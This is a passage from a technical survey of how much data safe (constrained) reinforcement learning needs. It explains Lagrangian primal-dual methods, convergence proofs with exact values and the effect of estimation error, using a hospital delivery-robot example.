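# How many samples it takes to learn a safe, near-optimal policy: proofs with exact value functions and proofs with estimation error

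## The problem: maximise reward under a cost limit that must be learned from data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot or a program) learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward that follows its actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that records harm such as a collision or an overrun power budget. The usual mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The task is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a fixed limit.

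If the states and actions are finite and every probability in the environment is known, a CMDP can be written as a linear program, which software solves routinely. People who build such agents rarely know these probabilities. They have to estimate a policy's cost from data, so any claim that the policy stays within the limit also depends on an estimate. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al.) lists "How much training data is required to find a safe policy?" among the field's five basic questions. Some proofs give a number of samples. Others assume that the algorithm receives the true value of every policy it tries, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't establish how much data is needed.

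### Reward, cost and the limit

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry parcels. On the short route, through the lobby, the robot delivers 10 parcels per shift and averages 0.5 collisions. On the long route, through a service corridor, it delivers 6 parcels per shift and averages 0.1 collisions. The hospital will accept an average of at most 0.3 collisions per shift.

A CMDP describes such a case with $S$ states (where the robot is, what it carries), $A$ actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $b$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its reward value and cost value are

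$$V_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad V_c^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes later steps count for less, and the average runs over starting states, the policy's own randomness and the environment's. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b.$$

Other papers divide time into episodes of $H$ steps and add up reward and cost without discounting. In discounted problems, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays roughly the same role as $H$. If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, values range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting and from 0 to $H$ without it. An error of 1 therefore matters far more in a ten-step task than in a thousand-step one. Some papers rescale values to lie between 0 and 1, and Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári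 (2022) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that they cannot compare their bounds directly with an earlier result for this reason.

In many papers, including Vaswani and colleagues', $c$ measures something good and the constraint is $V_c\ge b$. Replacing $c$ by $1-c$ and $b$ by $1/(1-\gamma)-b$ turns this into a cost limit, so the two forms are equivalent.

The constraint $V_c\le b$ limits only expected cost. A limit of 0.3 expected collisions per shift allows one collision in each of three shifts out of ten, or thirty collisions in one shift out of a hundred. Gu and colleagues list stricter alternatives, which a theorem about $V_c\le b$ does not cover. A probabilistic constraint requires total cost to stay under the limit in at least a stated share of runs, and instantaneous constraints apply at every step.

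### What counts as a solution

No finite amount of data identifies the best policy exactly, so proofs aim for a policy that is nearly optimal, and they differ over how nearly it must obey the limit. Write $V_r^*$ for the reward value of the best policy that meets the constraint. Relaxed feasibility asks the algorithm to return a policy $\hat\pi$ for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b+\varepsilon.$$

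Strict feasibility asks for a policy for which, with the same probability,

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, relaxed feasibility would let the robot average 0.35 collisions. The same $\varepsilon$ is used for parcels and collisions for convenience, but Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ.

The probability $1-\delta$ is taken over the data the algorithm learns from, not over what happens in a given shift. If a thousand hospitals each gathered their own data and ran the same algorithm with $\delta=0.01$, at most about ten should expect to get a policy that misses the guarantee. For the rest, the guarantee limits only the average cost, so collisions can still happen. "Zero violation", the usual phrase for strict feasibility, therefore means that the expected cost does not exceed the limit, with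 high probability over the data.

How hard the strict version is depends on how much room the limit leaves. The Slater constant measures that room:

$$\zeta=b-\min_\pi V_c^\pi .$$

The robot can get its collisions down to 0.1, so $\zeta=0.2$. If the hospital lowered the limit to 0.11, $\zeta$ would shrink to 0.01, and an algorithm would need very precise cost estimates to tell a permitted policy from a forbidden one. Strict feasibility requires more data, and the amount grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. Nobody is likely to know $\zeta$ beforehand. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm takes it as an input, but they show how to estimate it to within a factor of two from additional samples.

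### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The robot's short route averages more collisions than the hospital allows, and its long route averages fewer. If the robot tosses a fair coin each shift to choose between them, it averages 8 parcels and exactly 0.3 collisions. That is two more parcels than it would average by always taking the long route.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an even smaller example. There are two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the expected cost must not exceed zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it never moves, its expected reward is 1/4. If it always moves, its expected cost is 1/2, which is over the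 limit. If it moves with probability 1/3, its expected cost is exactly zero and its expected reward is 1/2, twice that of never moving, the only deterministic policy within the limit.

The 1/3 depends on where the agent tends to start. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of moving rises to 2/3. In an ordinary Markov decision process, which has no constraint, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state. CMDPs lack this property, which affects the proofs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that a standard argument for counting samples fails with a constraint because the best policy for the whole episode need not be the best from the middle of it onwards.

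Very little randomness is necessary, though. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved a similar result for long-run averages. With $K$ constraints, randomising in at most $K$ states is enough, so a single cost limit requires it in at most one state.

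An engineer may still refuse to let a coin flip choose the robot's route, because that choice is hard to justify to an injured visitor. Szepesvári takes this objection about accountability seriously, but shows that if randomness is banned, even checking whether a deterministic policy exists that satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every large case. Ross offers an alternative to the coin when there is a single limit on a long-run average. A fixed rotation, with the lobby one day and the corridor the next, does just as well.

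### A price on cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-b),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ is the reward forfeited per unit of cost over the limit. The constrained problem is the same as $\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)$. If a policy exceeds the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity. If it keeps to the limit, the minimum is just $V_r^\pi$.

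Strong duality means that maximising over policies and minimising over the Lagrange multiplier give the same answer in either order, so one can search for the optimal policy and multiplier together. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, derive this from the Slater condition, which says that some policy satisfies the limit with some slack. Strong duality holds even though a policy's value is not a concave function of its parameters, because the value is linear in how often the policy visits each state–action pair. Ding and colleagues also bound the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has slack $\zeta$, then $\lambda^*\le(V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi})/\zeta$. For the robot, the bound is $(8-6)/0.2=10$, which equals the optimal multiplier of 10 parcels per collision.

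With a multiplier of 10, the short route scores $10-10\times0.5=5$ and the long route scores $6-10\times0.1=5$. Every mixture of the two also scores 5, including mixtures that exceed the cost limit. The main warning in Szepesvári's post is that the correct multiplier does not by itself determine the correct policy.

A primal-dual method therefore keeps adjusting both. In round $t$ it does two things:

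$$\pi_t\leftarrow\text{improve the policy for the reward } r-\lambda_t c,$$

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,U]}\big[\lambda_t+\eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ controls how much it changes, and the projection keeps it between 0 and a ceiling $U$ above $\lambda^*$. Improving the policy for $r-\lambda_tc$ is an unconstrained reinforcement-learning problem. Vaswani and colleagues solve it completely in every round, while Ding and colleagues take one step of natural policy gradient, a rescaled form of gradient ascent.

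With step size $\eta=15$ and an initial Lagrange multiplier of zero, the robot chooses the lobby, which exceeds the cost limit by 0.2, so the multiplier rises by 3. After four such rounds the multiplier is 12 and the robot switches to the corridor. The corridor is 0.2 under the limit, so the multiplier drops to 9, and the robot returns to the lobby and alternates between the two from then on. Averaged over many rounds, the robot splits its shifts evenly, which is optimal, but its policy in any single round is not optimal. Many theorems therefore concern a mixture policy, drawn at random from the policies of all the rounds, rather than the policy from the last round.

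### Where the values enter

That loop uses values in two places, and errors have different effects in each. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, separate the two uses by building their algorithm from interchangeable parts, including a solver that finds a good policy for a given reward and an evaluator that estimates the policy's cost value so that the algorithm can update $\lambda$. Each of these has its own error bound, and the guarantee depends on the larger one. If neither error exceeds $f$, then under relaxed feasibility the returned mixture is within $4f$ of the best reward and at most $6f$ over the cost limit.

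To improve the policy, the solver needs to rank actions by $r-\lambda c$, and an estimate that is too low by the same amount for every policy doesn't change the ranking. But updating $\lambda$ requires the value of $V_c^{\pi_t}-b$, where the same error has the same effect as raising the limit. Suppose the robot's estimates are all 0.3 collisions a shift too low. The lobby still looks worse than the corridor, but its estimate is now 0.2, well under the limit. As a result, $\lambda$ stays at zero and the robot stays in the lobby, where it has 0.5 collisions a shift, and the solver's estimates give no sign of the violation.

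Bad luck can also do this. Suppose the hospital estimates the cost of the lobby once, from ten shifts, and reuses that estimate in every round. If collisions are independent, there is about a one in eight chance that ten lobby shifts produce two or fewer collisions, which gives an estimate of 0.2 or less. With a hundred shifts, the chance of an estimate under the limit is around one in a thousand.

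### Three kinds of error

When a trained policy turns out to cost too much, the cause may be too few updates, too little data, or too crude a model. A short piece of bookkeeping shows how the causes add up. Let $\hat V_c$ be the estimated cost value and $b'$ the limit that the algorithm imposes on its estimates, which need not equal the true limit $b$. For any policy,

$$V_c^{\pi}-b=(V_c^{\pi}-\hat V_c^{\pi})+(\hat V_c^{\pi}-b')+(b'-b).$$

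The middle bracket contains the optimisation error, which arises because the algorithm stops before it has solved the problem that its own estimates define. Running more rounds reduces this error. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues needs a number of rounds that grows as $1/\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}^2$ to bring it below $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

Further rounds do not reduce the first bracket, which holds the estimation error. Only more data reduces it, and slowly, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. This is why $1/\varepsilon^2$ appears in so many bounds. The algorithm also chooses its policy using the same data that it uses to judge the policy, so it is more likely to choose one whose cost is underestimated from those data. Liu, Yang and Vaswani therefore require their evaluator to be accurate even for policies that depend on the data, which is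 a stronger requirement than accuracy for a policy fixed in advance.

The designer controls the last bracket. Strict guarantees generally rely on setting $b'=b-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a safety margin. If $\Delta$ is at least as large as the sum of the other two brackets, the true cost stays within the limit.

Approximation error is part of the first bracket, and more data does not remove it. With a small table of states, an algorithm can store a separate number for each entry. With camera images, it must fit a function, which may be unable to represent the true values. If the robot's model has no input for how crowded the lobby is, a million shifts of data will let it estimate the average collision rate but not the rate at visiting hour. Ding and colleagues include this error as a separate term, $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$, alongside the terms that vanish with more samples. Liu, Yang and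 Vaswani avoid it by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in a known list of $d$ features. If that is only roughly true, the error returns.

The cleaner proofs assume exact evaluation, meaning that the algorithm receives the true values, or true gradients, of its current policy. This removes estimation error. Most of these proofs also avoid approximation error by using a table with a free parameter for every state and action. Approximation error can remain when the class of policies is restricted, because even an algorithm with perfect knowledge of every policy in the class falls short if the class contains no good one. Ding and colleagues' rates for restricted classes include a term for that shortfall. In either case, the proof measures how fast optimisation error disappears.

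### Where data come from, and what counts as one sample

The least restrictive way to collect data is through a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. Vaswani and colleagues draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair, $SAN$ in all, so they can sample from rare states without first having to reach them. Liu, Yang and Vaswani mention the driving simulator CARLA as a practical example. A guarantee based on such data applies to the simulated streets, and the theorem does not address how well they match real ones.

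An agent that learns by acting does not have this freedom. The robot starts every shift at the depot, and to learn about the far end of the east wing it has to drive there. It must explore on purpose, and any collisions along the way are real. Both definitions of feasibility apply only to the final policy, so an algorithm can satisfy the strict one even if it often violated the cost limit during training.

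With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot request new samples or explore. It has only a log produced by some earlier policy, such as years of records from human-driven trolleys. If nobody ever took a trolley through the lobby at noon, the log contains no data about what happens there. Results for this setting therefore need an assumption about how well the log covers the policies of interest.

Bounds also differ in what they count. A transition is one step, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. A rollout is a run of many transitions under one policy, and an episode is a run of exactly $H$ transitions. An iteration is one update of the policy, and the amount of data it uses depends on the method. Vaswani and colleagues collect their data once and run every iteration on the same estimates, so extra iterations take more computing time but no more data. In the sample-based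 version of Ding and colleagues' method, each iteration needs new rollouts. For a finite table, they report on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations but $1/\varepsilon^4$ rollouts. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, constants aside, that is ten thousand iterations and a hundred million rollouts, so mistaking the iteration count for the number of rollouts would understate the data needed by a factor of ten thousand.

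Comparing a bound on episodes with a bound on transitions can mislead unless both are converted to the same unit. Under relaxed feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang need a number of episodes that grows as $H^3$, and Vaswani and colleagues need a number of transitions that grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. Each episode contains $H$ transitions, so the first bound grows as $H^4$ in transitions, which is a factor of $H$ more than the second if $H$ is treated as equivalent to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The extra factor arises because Liu, Li and Yang let the transition probabilities change at every step of the episode, which leaves $H$ times as many of them to estimate.

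## Proofs that assume exact values

Proofs about learning algorithms take much of their structure from the linear program that solves a fully known CMDP, so this section covers that program first.

### The linear program for a known CMDP

The program describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. With discounting, this state-action frequency is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

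The frequencies of a policy add up to 1, and both of its values are weighted sums of them. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the CMDP becomes

$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b,$$

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s.$$

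The last line requires the agent to be in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. *DOPE* (2021), a paper on safe exploration, gives the formula for converting a solution back into a policy. The probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $d(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency of $s$.

The hospital robot makes one choice per shift, so its frequencies are the share $x$ of lobby shifts and the share $1-x$ of corridor shifts. The program maximises $10x+6(1-x)$ subject to $0.5x+0.1(1-x)\le0.3$. The solution is $x=1/2$, which is the coin toss.

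The linear program also shows why an optimal policy needs little randomness when there is only one cost limit. The program has $S$ balance equations and one limit, and a solvable linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints, here $S+1$. Each state the agent visits has at least one nonzero unknown, so at most one state can have two and require a random choice between actions.

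The program has $SA$ unknowns. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with ten battery levels has 100,000 states, and five actions make half a million unknowns, which good software can still handle. If the state also records the positions of ten visitors on the same grid, the number of states grows by a factor of $10^{40}$. The program also needs the transition probabilities. In *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the program's size and its need for transition probabilities as reasons for using gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly and can work from simulated runs.

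After that switch, the problem is no longer linear. Suppose the robot reaches the lobby only by turning left at two junctions in a row, with probability $p$ at the first and $q$ at the second. It then averages $6+4pq$ parcels and $0.1+0.4pq$ collisions. The policies $(p,q)=(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ both average exactly 0.3 collisions, but the policy halfway between them, $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$, averages 0.325 and exceeds the limit. So the set of permitted policies is not convex. The reward isn't concave either, because the policy halfway between never turning left (6 parcels) and always turning left (10 parcels) averages 7 parcels, which is below the midpoint of 8. On problems like this, general theorems about gradient methods guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change helps. Such a point may be far from the best policy.

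If the robot instead tosses a coin at the start of each shift to choose between the two permitted policies, it averages 0.3 collisions. The proof below depends on the fact that averaging frequencies keeps the robot within the limit, while averaging action probabilities may not.

### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Most earlier guarantees for gradient methods on CMDPs either were asymptotic, with no convergence rate, or covered only stationary points. In 2020 Ding and colleagues published the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) and proved a rate at which it converges to the global optimum. NPG-PD is a version of the loop that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint.

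The policy is a softmax table. It has one number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and the probability of $a$ in $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. In round $t$ the algorithm receives the exact advantages of its current policy. The reward advantage $A_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward value gained by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout, and $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same for cost. The algorithm combines them at the current price and reweights the actions:

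$$A_t(s,a)=A_r^{\pi_t}(s,a)-\lambda_t\,A_c^{\pi_t}(s,a),\qquad \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)\Big).$$

It also receives the exact cost value of the current policy and uses it to update the Lagrange multiplier as usual, with step size $\eta_2$ and upper bound $U=2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$.

An ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so the parameters for rarely visited states barely change. The natural gradient rescales this gradient to correct for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. In a softmax table, the rescaling cancels the weighting, so even rarely visited states get full-sized updates.

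The robot's choice of route can be treated as a single decision with $\gamma=0$. The lobby brings 4 more parcels and 0.4 more collisions than the corridor, so each update multiplies the odds of choosing the lobby by $\exp(\eta_1(4-0.4\lambda))$. Suppose $\eta_1=0.1$ and $\eta_2=15$, and the robot starts with an even split between the routes and $\lambda=0$. The first update raises the lobby's share from 0.50 to 0.60 but leaves $\lambda$ at zero, because the even split produces exactly the allowed 0.3 collisions. The second raises the share to 0.69 and $\lambda$ to about 0.6. The share keeps growing until $\lambda$ passes 10, when the exponent becomes negative and the robot begins to shift back to the corridor.

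For rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Ding and colleagues prove that $T$ rounds with $\eta_1=2\log A$ and $\eta_2=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$ give

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_t}\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad \Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V_c^{\pi_t}-b\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\zeta+4\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on both counts takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

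With $\gamma=0.9$, values run from 0 to 10, and bringing the first bound down to 0.1 takes 49 million updates. After that many updates, the bound on the average violation is 0.09 if $\zeta=1$, but 0.29 if $\zeta=0.1$, nearly three times the slack. These are worst-case figures, and a real run may do much better. The method also requires knowing how much slack some policy has, because the ceiling $U$ depends on $\zeta$.

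Both bounds concern averages over rounds, so the guarantee belongs to the mixture policy and not to the policy from the last round.

### How the proof gets round nonconvexity

Ding and colleagues show that each update raises the combination $V_r-\lambda_tV_c$, but the reward alone may fall, or the cost may rise. They therefore measure regret, the total shortfall over all rounds relative to a fixed policy, here the optimal $\pi^*$.

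The proof turns on an identity called the performance difference lemma. For the combined reward $r-\lambda_tc$, the optimal policy beats the current one by exactly

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\,A_t(s,a),$$

where $d^*(s)$ is how often $\pi^*$ visits state $s$. These weights are the same in every round, because they belong to $\pi^*$ and not to the changing policy $\pi_t$. Inside each state, all that remains is to spread probability over actions that receive new scores each round, and that problem is linear. The softmax update is a standard method for it, multiplicative weights, with a well-known analysis. The analysis tracks how far $\pi_t$ is from $\pi^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Summed over rounds, the changes in this distance cancel except for the starting value, which is at most $\log A$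 if the algorithm starts from uniform probabilities. Ding and colleagues arrive at

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_t}+\lambda_t\big(V_c^{\pi_t}-V_c^{\pi^*}\big)\Big]\le\frac{\log A}{\eta_1T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+\frac{2\eta_2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The last term arises because the multiplier $\lambda_t$ changes between rounds, which changes the reward that the policy is updated to maximize. A smaller $\eta_2$ shrinks that term, but it also makes the multiplier respond more slowly to a violation, which adds a term proportional to $1/(\eta_2T)$ later in the proof. Setting $\eta_2$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ balances the two terms and produces the $1/\sqrt T$ in the theorem. Summing the changes in $\lambda_t^2$ in a similar way then removes the terms containing $\lambda_t$ and leaves the bound on reward.

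The violation takes more work. Write $\bar V_r$ and $\bar V_c$ for the averages over all rounds. Comparing the prices that the algorithm used with a constant price of $U$ gives

$$V_r^*-\bar V_r+U\,[\bar V_c-b]_+\le\kappa_T,$$

where $\kappa_T$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. This doesn't yet bound the violation, because policies that exceed the limit can earn more than $V_r^*$, and the difference $V_r^*-\bar V_r$ is then negative. Strong duality limits how negative it can get. Exceeding the limit by $v$ gains at most $\lambda^*v$ in reward, so for the robot an extra 0.1 collisions buys at most one parcel. The Slater condition supplies the bound on $\lambda^*$ that lets the designer set $U$ to at least $2\lambda^*$. The penalty is then at least twice the possible gain, and the average violation cannot exceed $2\kappa_T/U$.

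Strong duality is a statement about policies, so the proof needs a single policy with the values $\bar V_r$ and $\bar V_c$. In the linear program, the average of $T$ frequency tables satisfies the same balance equations as each table, so it is the frequency table of some policy, whose values are exactly these averages. The argument works even though the objective is not concave in the policy's parameters.

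To achieve strict feasibility, Ding and colleagues lower the limit by a margin of order $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < \zeta/2$, and run the same algorithm. The average violation drops to zero, and the number of updates stays of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The margin only has to cover optimisation error, because exact evaluation has no estimation error.

### What "dimension-free" leaves out

Neither bound in the theorem contains $S$ or $A$. The number of states drops out because the weights $d^*(s)$ add up to 1 however many states there are, and the number of actions appears only as $\log A$, which the choice of $\eta_1$ cancels. Forty-nine million updates are therefore enough whether there are ten states or ten billion. Ding and colleagues call such a rate dimension-free.

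The theorem counts updates but not the work of evaluating the policy in each one. Every update rewrites a table of $SA$ entries and uses $SA$ exact advantages. If the transition probabilities are available, computing those advantages means solving a system of $S$ linear equations for the reward and another for the cost. If they aren't, the advantages have to be estimated from data, and the number of samples that any algorithm needs grows with both $S$ and $A$.

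Exact values alone do not make a rate dimension-free, though. Ding and colleagues also analyse the ordinary policy gradient with exact values, using a table of action probabilities instead of the softmax. Their bound grows in proportion to $SA$ and falls only as $1/T^{1/4}$. It also requires a starting distribution that covers every state and an initial policy that already earns at least as much as the constrained optimum. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the ordinary gradient performs that badly, but they suggest that the natural gradient helps.

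### Faster rates and what they assume

For ordinary MDPs, with no constraint, natural policy gradient needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates, or as few as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with suitable regularisation. The slower rate for CMDPs comes from the price. For the robot, the best achievable Lagrangian at price $\lambda$ is

$$D(\lambda)=\max(10-0.2\lambda,\ 6+0.2\lambda),$$

which is V-shaped with its lowest point at $\lambda=10$. The slope is 0.2 on either side, however close $\lambda$ comes to 10, so steps of a fixed size keep jumping across the bottom, and steps small enough to settle take a long time to get there. In general, gradient methods on functions with such kinks cannot beat $1/\sqrt T$. In 2021, three groups working at about the same time found ways round this.

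Liu and colleagues' policy mirror descent–primal dual method (PMD-PD) replaces the multiplier $\lambda_k$ in the policy update with $\lambda_k+\eta'(V_c^{\pi_k}-b)$. This counts the latest violation twice, so the multiplier responds sooner. The method also adds a term that penalises large changes from the previous policy. Its effect fades as successive policies get closer together, so it doesn't bias the final result. The average reward gap and violation both fall as $\log(T)/T$. The proof assumes only the Slater condition, and the method can be run without knowing $\zeta$ because the multiplier has no upper limit.

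However, PMD-PD's bound on the reward gap grows faster with task length, as $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ against $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for NPG-PD. Solving both bounds for $T$, with constants and logarithms left out, gives $1/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon)$ updates for PMD-PD and $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for NPG-PD, so PMD-PD has the better guarantee only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $1-\gamma$. In practice, it may also do better at larger $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues ran both on a random CMDP with 20 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.8$. The reward gap of NPG-PD fell roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ and that of PMD-PD nearly as $1/T$, even though they ran PMD-PD with one policy step per round and the theorem requires a number that grows with the length of the run.

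The other two groups smooth out the kink by adding a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With $\tau=1$, the robot's best lobby share is 0.60 at a price of 9, 0.50 at 10 and 0.40 at 11. Without the bonus, it would jump from 1 to 0 at a price of 10. Accelerated gradient methods, which use momentum, work well on a smooth function. But the bonus also distorts the answer by up to $\tau\log A/(1-\gamma)$ in reward, so $\tau$ has to shrink along with $\varepsilon$, which makes the bend sharper again.

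Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, reach a rate of about $1/\varepsilon$ for the problem that includes the bonus, but their method takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates for the original problem, no better than NPG-PD. Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, combine the bonus with a penalty on large values of $\lambda$ and solve the original problem in about $1/\varepsilon$ exact evaluations. Their result, like those for NPG-PD and PMD-PD, is for an average, but theirs gives most weight to late rounds.

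With a single limit, the case followed here, only one Lagrange multiplier has to be found, so Ying and colleagues search for it by bisection. They compute the best policy at the midpoint of the interval, keep the upper half if that policy exceeds the limit and the lower half if it does not, and repeat. This takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ policy updates. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving out constants, that is about 21, against 100 for a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ and 10,000 for $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) extends the idea of discarding parts of the search region to problems with a few constraints.

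Smoothing needs further assumptions about the environment, which fit safety problems poorly. Ying and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. Starting each run from a random state would ensure this, but it would also change the problem, because the best policy in a CMDP depends on where the agent starts. Liu and colleagues also object that a safe agent has to avoid dangerous states even at the start.

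Li and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity, which means that where the agent ends up in the long run does not depend on where it began. They consider this easy to satisfy because a policy with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability. That doesn't seem to be enough, because if a robot can get permanently stuck either at the bottom of the stairs or in a broken lift, its starting point affects which of the two happens, whatever its policy. Liu and colleagues similarly object that the assumption will generally fail in problems where some states are to be avoided altogether.

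Recent work has tried to remove such assumptions. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ exact gradient evaluations are enough with several constraints, without requiring that the agent can reach every state. This is no faster than NPG-PD, but the guarantee covers the single policy the algorithm returns at the end.

### The case for and against exact values

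The best argument for assuming exact values is that an update rule that fails with perfect information cannot be expected to work with estimates. NPG-PD might have cycled forever or settled on a poor stationary point, and before 2020 nobody had proved a convergence rate that ruled this out. If it had failed in an experiment with estimated values, the experimenter could not have told whether the rule or the data was at fault. The proof with exact values shows that the rule itself does not cause such a failure.

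Estimation error can often be added to these proofs afterwards, too. In a second version of PMD-PD, Liu and colleagues replace each exact value with an average over simulated runs. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, a number that comes from the exact analysis, and each value needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so their sample bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$. This bound leaves out a factor of $SA$, which arises because the method estimates a value for every state and action. Ding and colleagues also give a sampled version of NPG-PD.

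Not every exact result carries over so easily, and the fastest ones look the most fragile. Ying and colleagues quote a bound for accelerated gradient descent when each gradient is off by up to $\delta_g$. After $T$ steps the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{T^2}+T^2\delta_g^2+\delta_g.$$

With exact gradients, only the first term remains. Otherwise, the middle term grows with every step, and keeping it as small as the first requires $\delta_g\le1/T^2$. The error of an average over $n$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so this would take about $T^4$ runs per gradient, or 100 million for $T=100$. This is only an upper bound, and a different analysis might require fewer runs. Ying and colleagues leave open whether their improved rates hold with sampled gradients.

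Bisection depends on exact values in a simpler way, because each round uses only whether the policy is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 collisions a shift and the policy at the midpoint averages 0.32, so the correct penalty lies in the upper half. If the hospital estimates that average from a hundred shifts, there is roughly a one in three chance that the estimate is 0.3 or below. In that case the search discards the upper half and can't return to it, so the robot ends up with about 0.32 collisions a shift even if every later answer is correct. The excess is small here because random errors tend to put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit only when the true average is close to it. An estimate that is consistently too low can fall below the limit even when the true average is much further above it.

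Exact values are available when the transition probabilities are known and the table is small enough to evaluate. In most such cases, the linear program will solve the problem anyway. People want gradient methods for the cases where it won't, and in those cases the values are nearly always estimates.

If the exact values come from a simulator built from the hospital's own logs, the theorems bound the violation only in that simulator. They do not specify how much data is needed to make the simulated collision rate accurate.

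## Proofs that count simulator samples, and the lower bound no algorithm can beat

A problem with a single decision shows why a strict cost limit needs more data than a relaxed one. The limit is 0.50. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.50, and action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.40. No policy has a cost below 0.40, so $\zeta=0.10$. The best policy always plays A.

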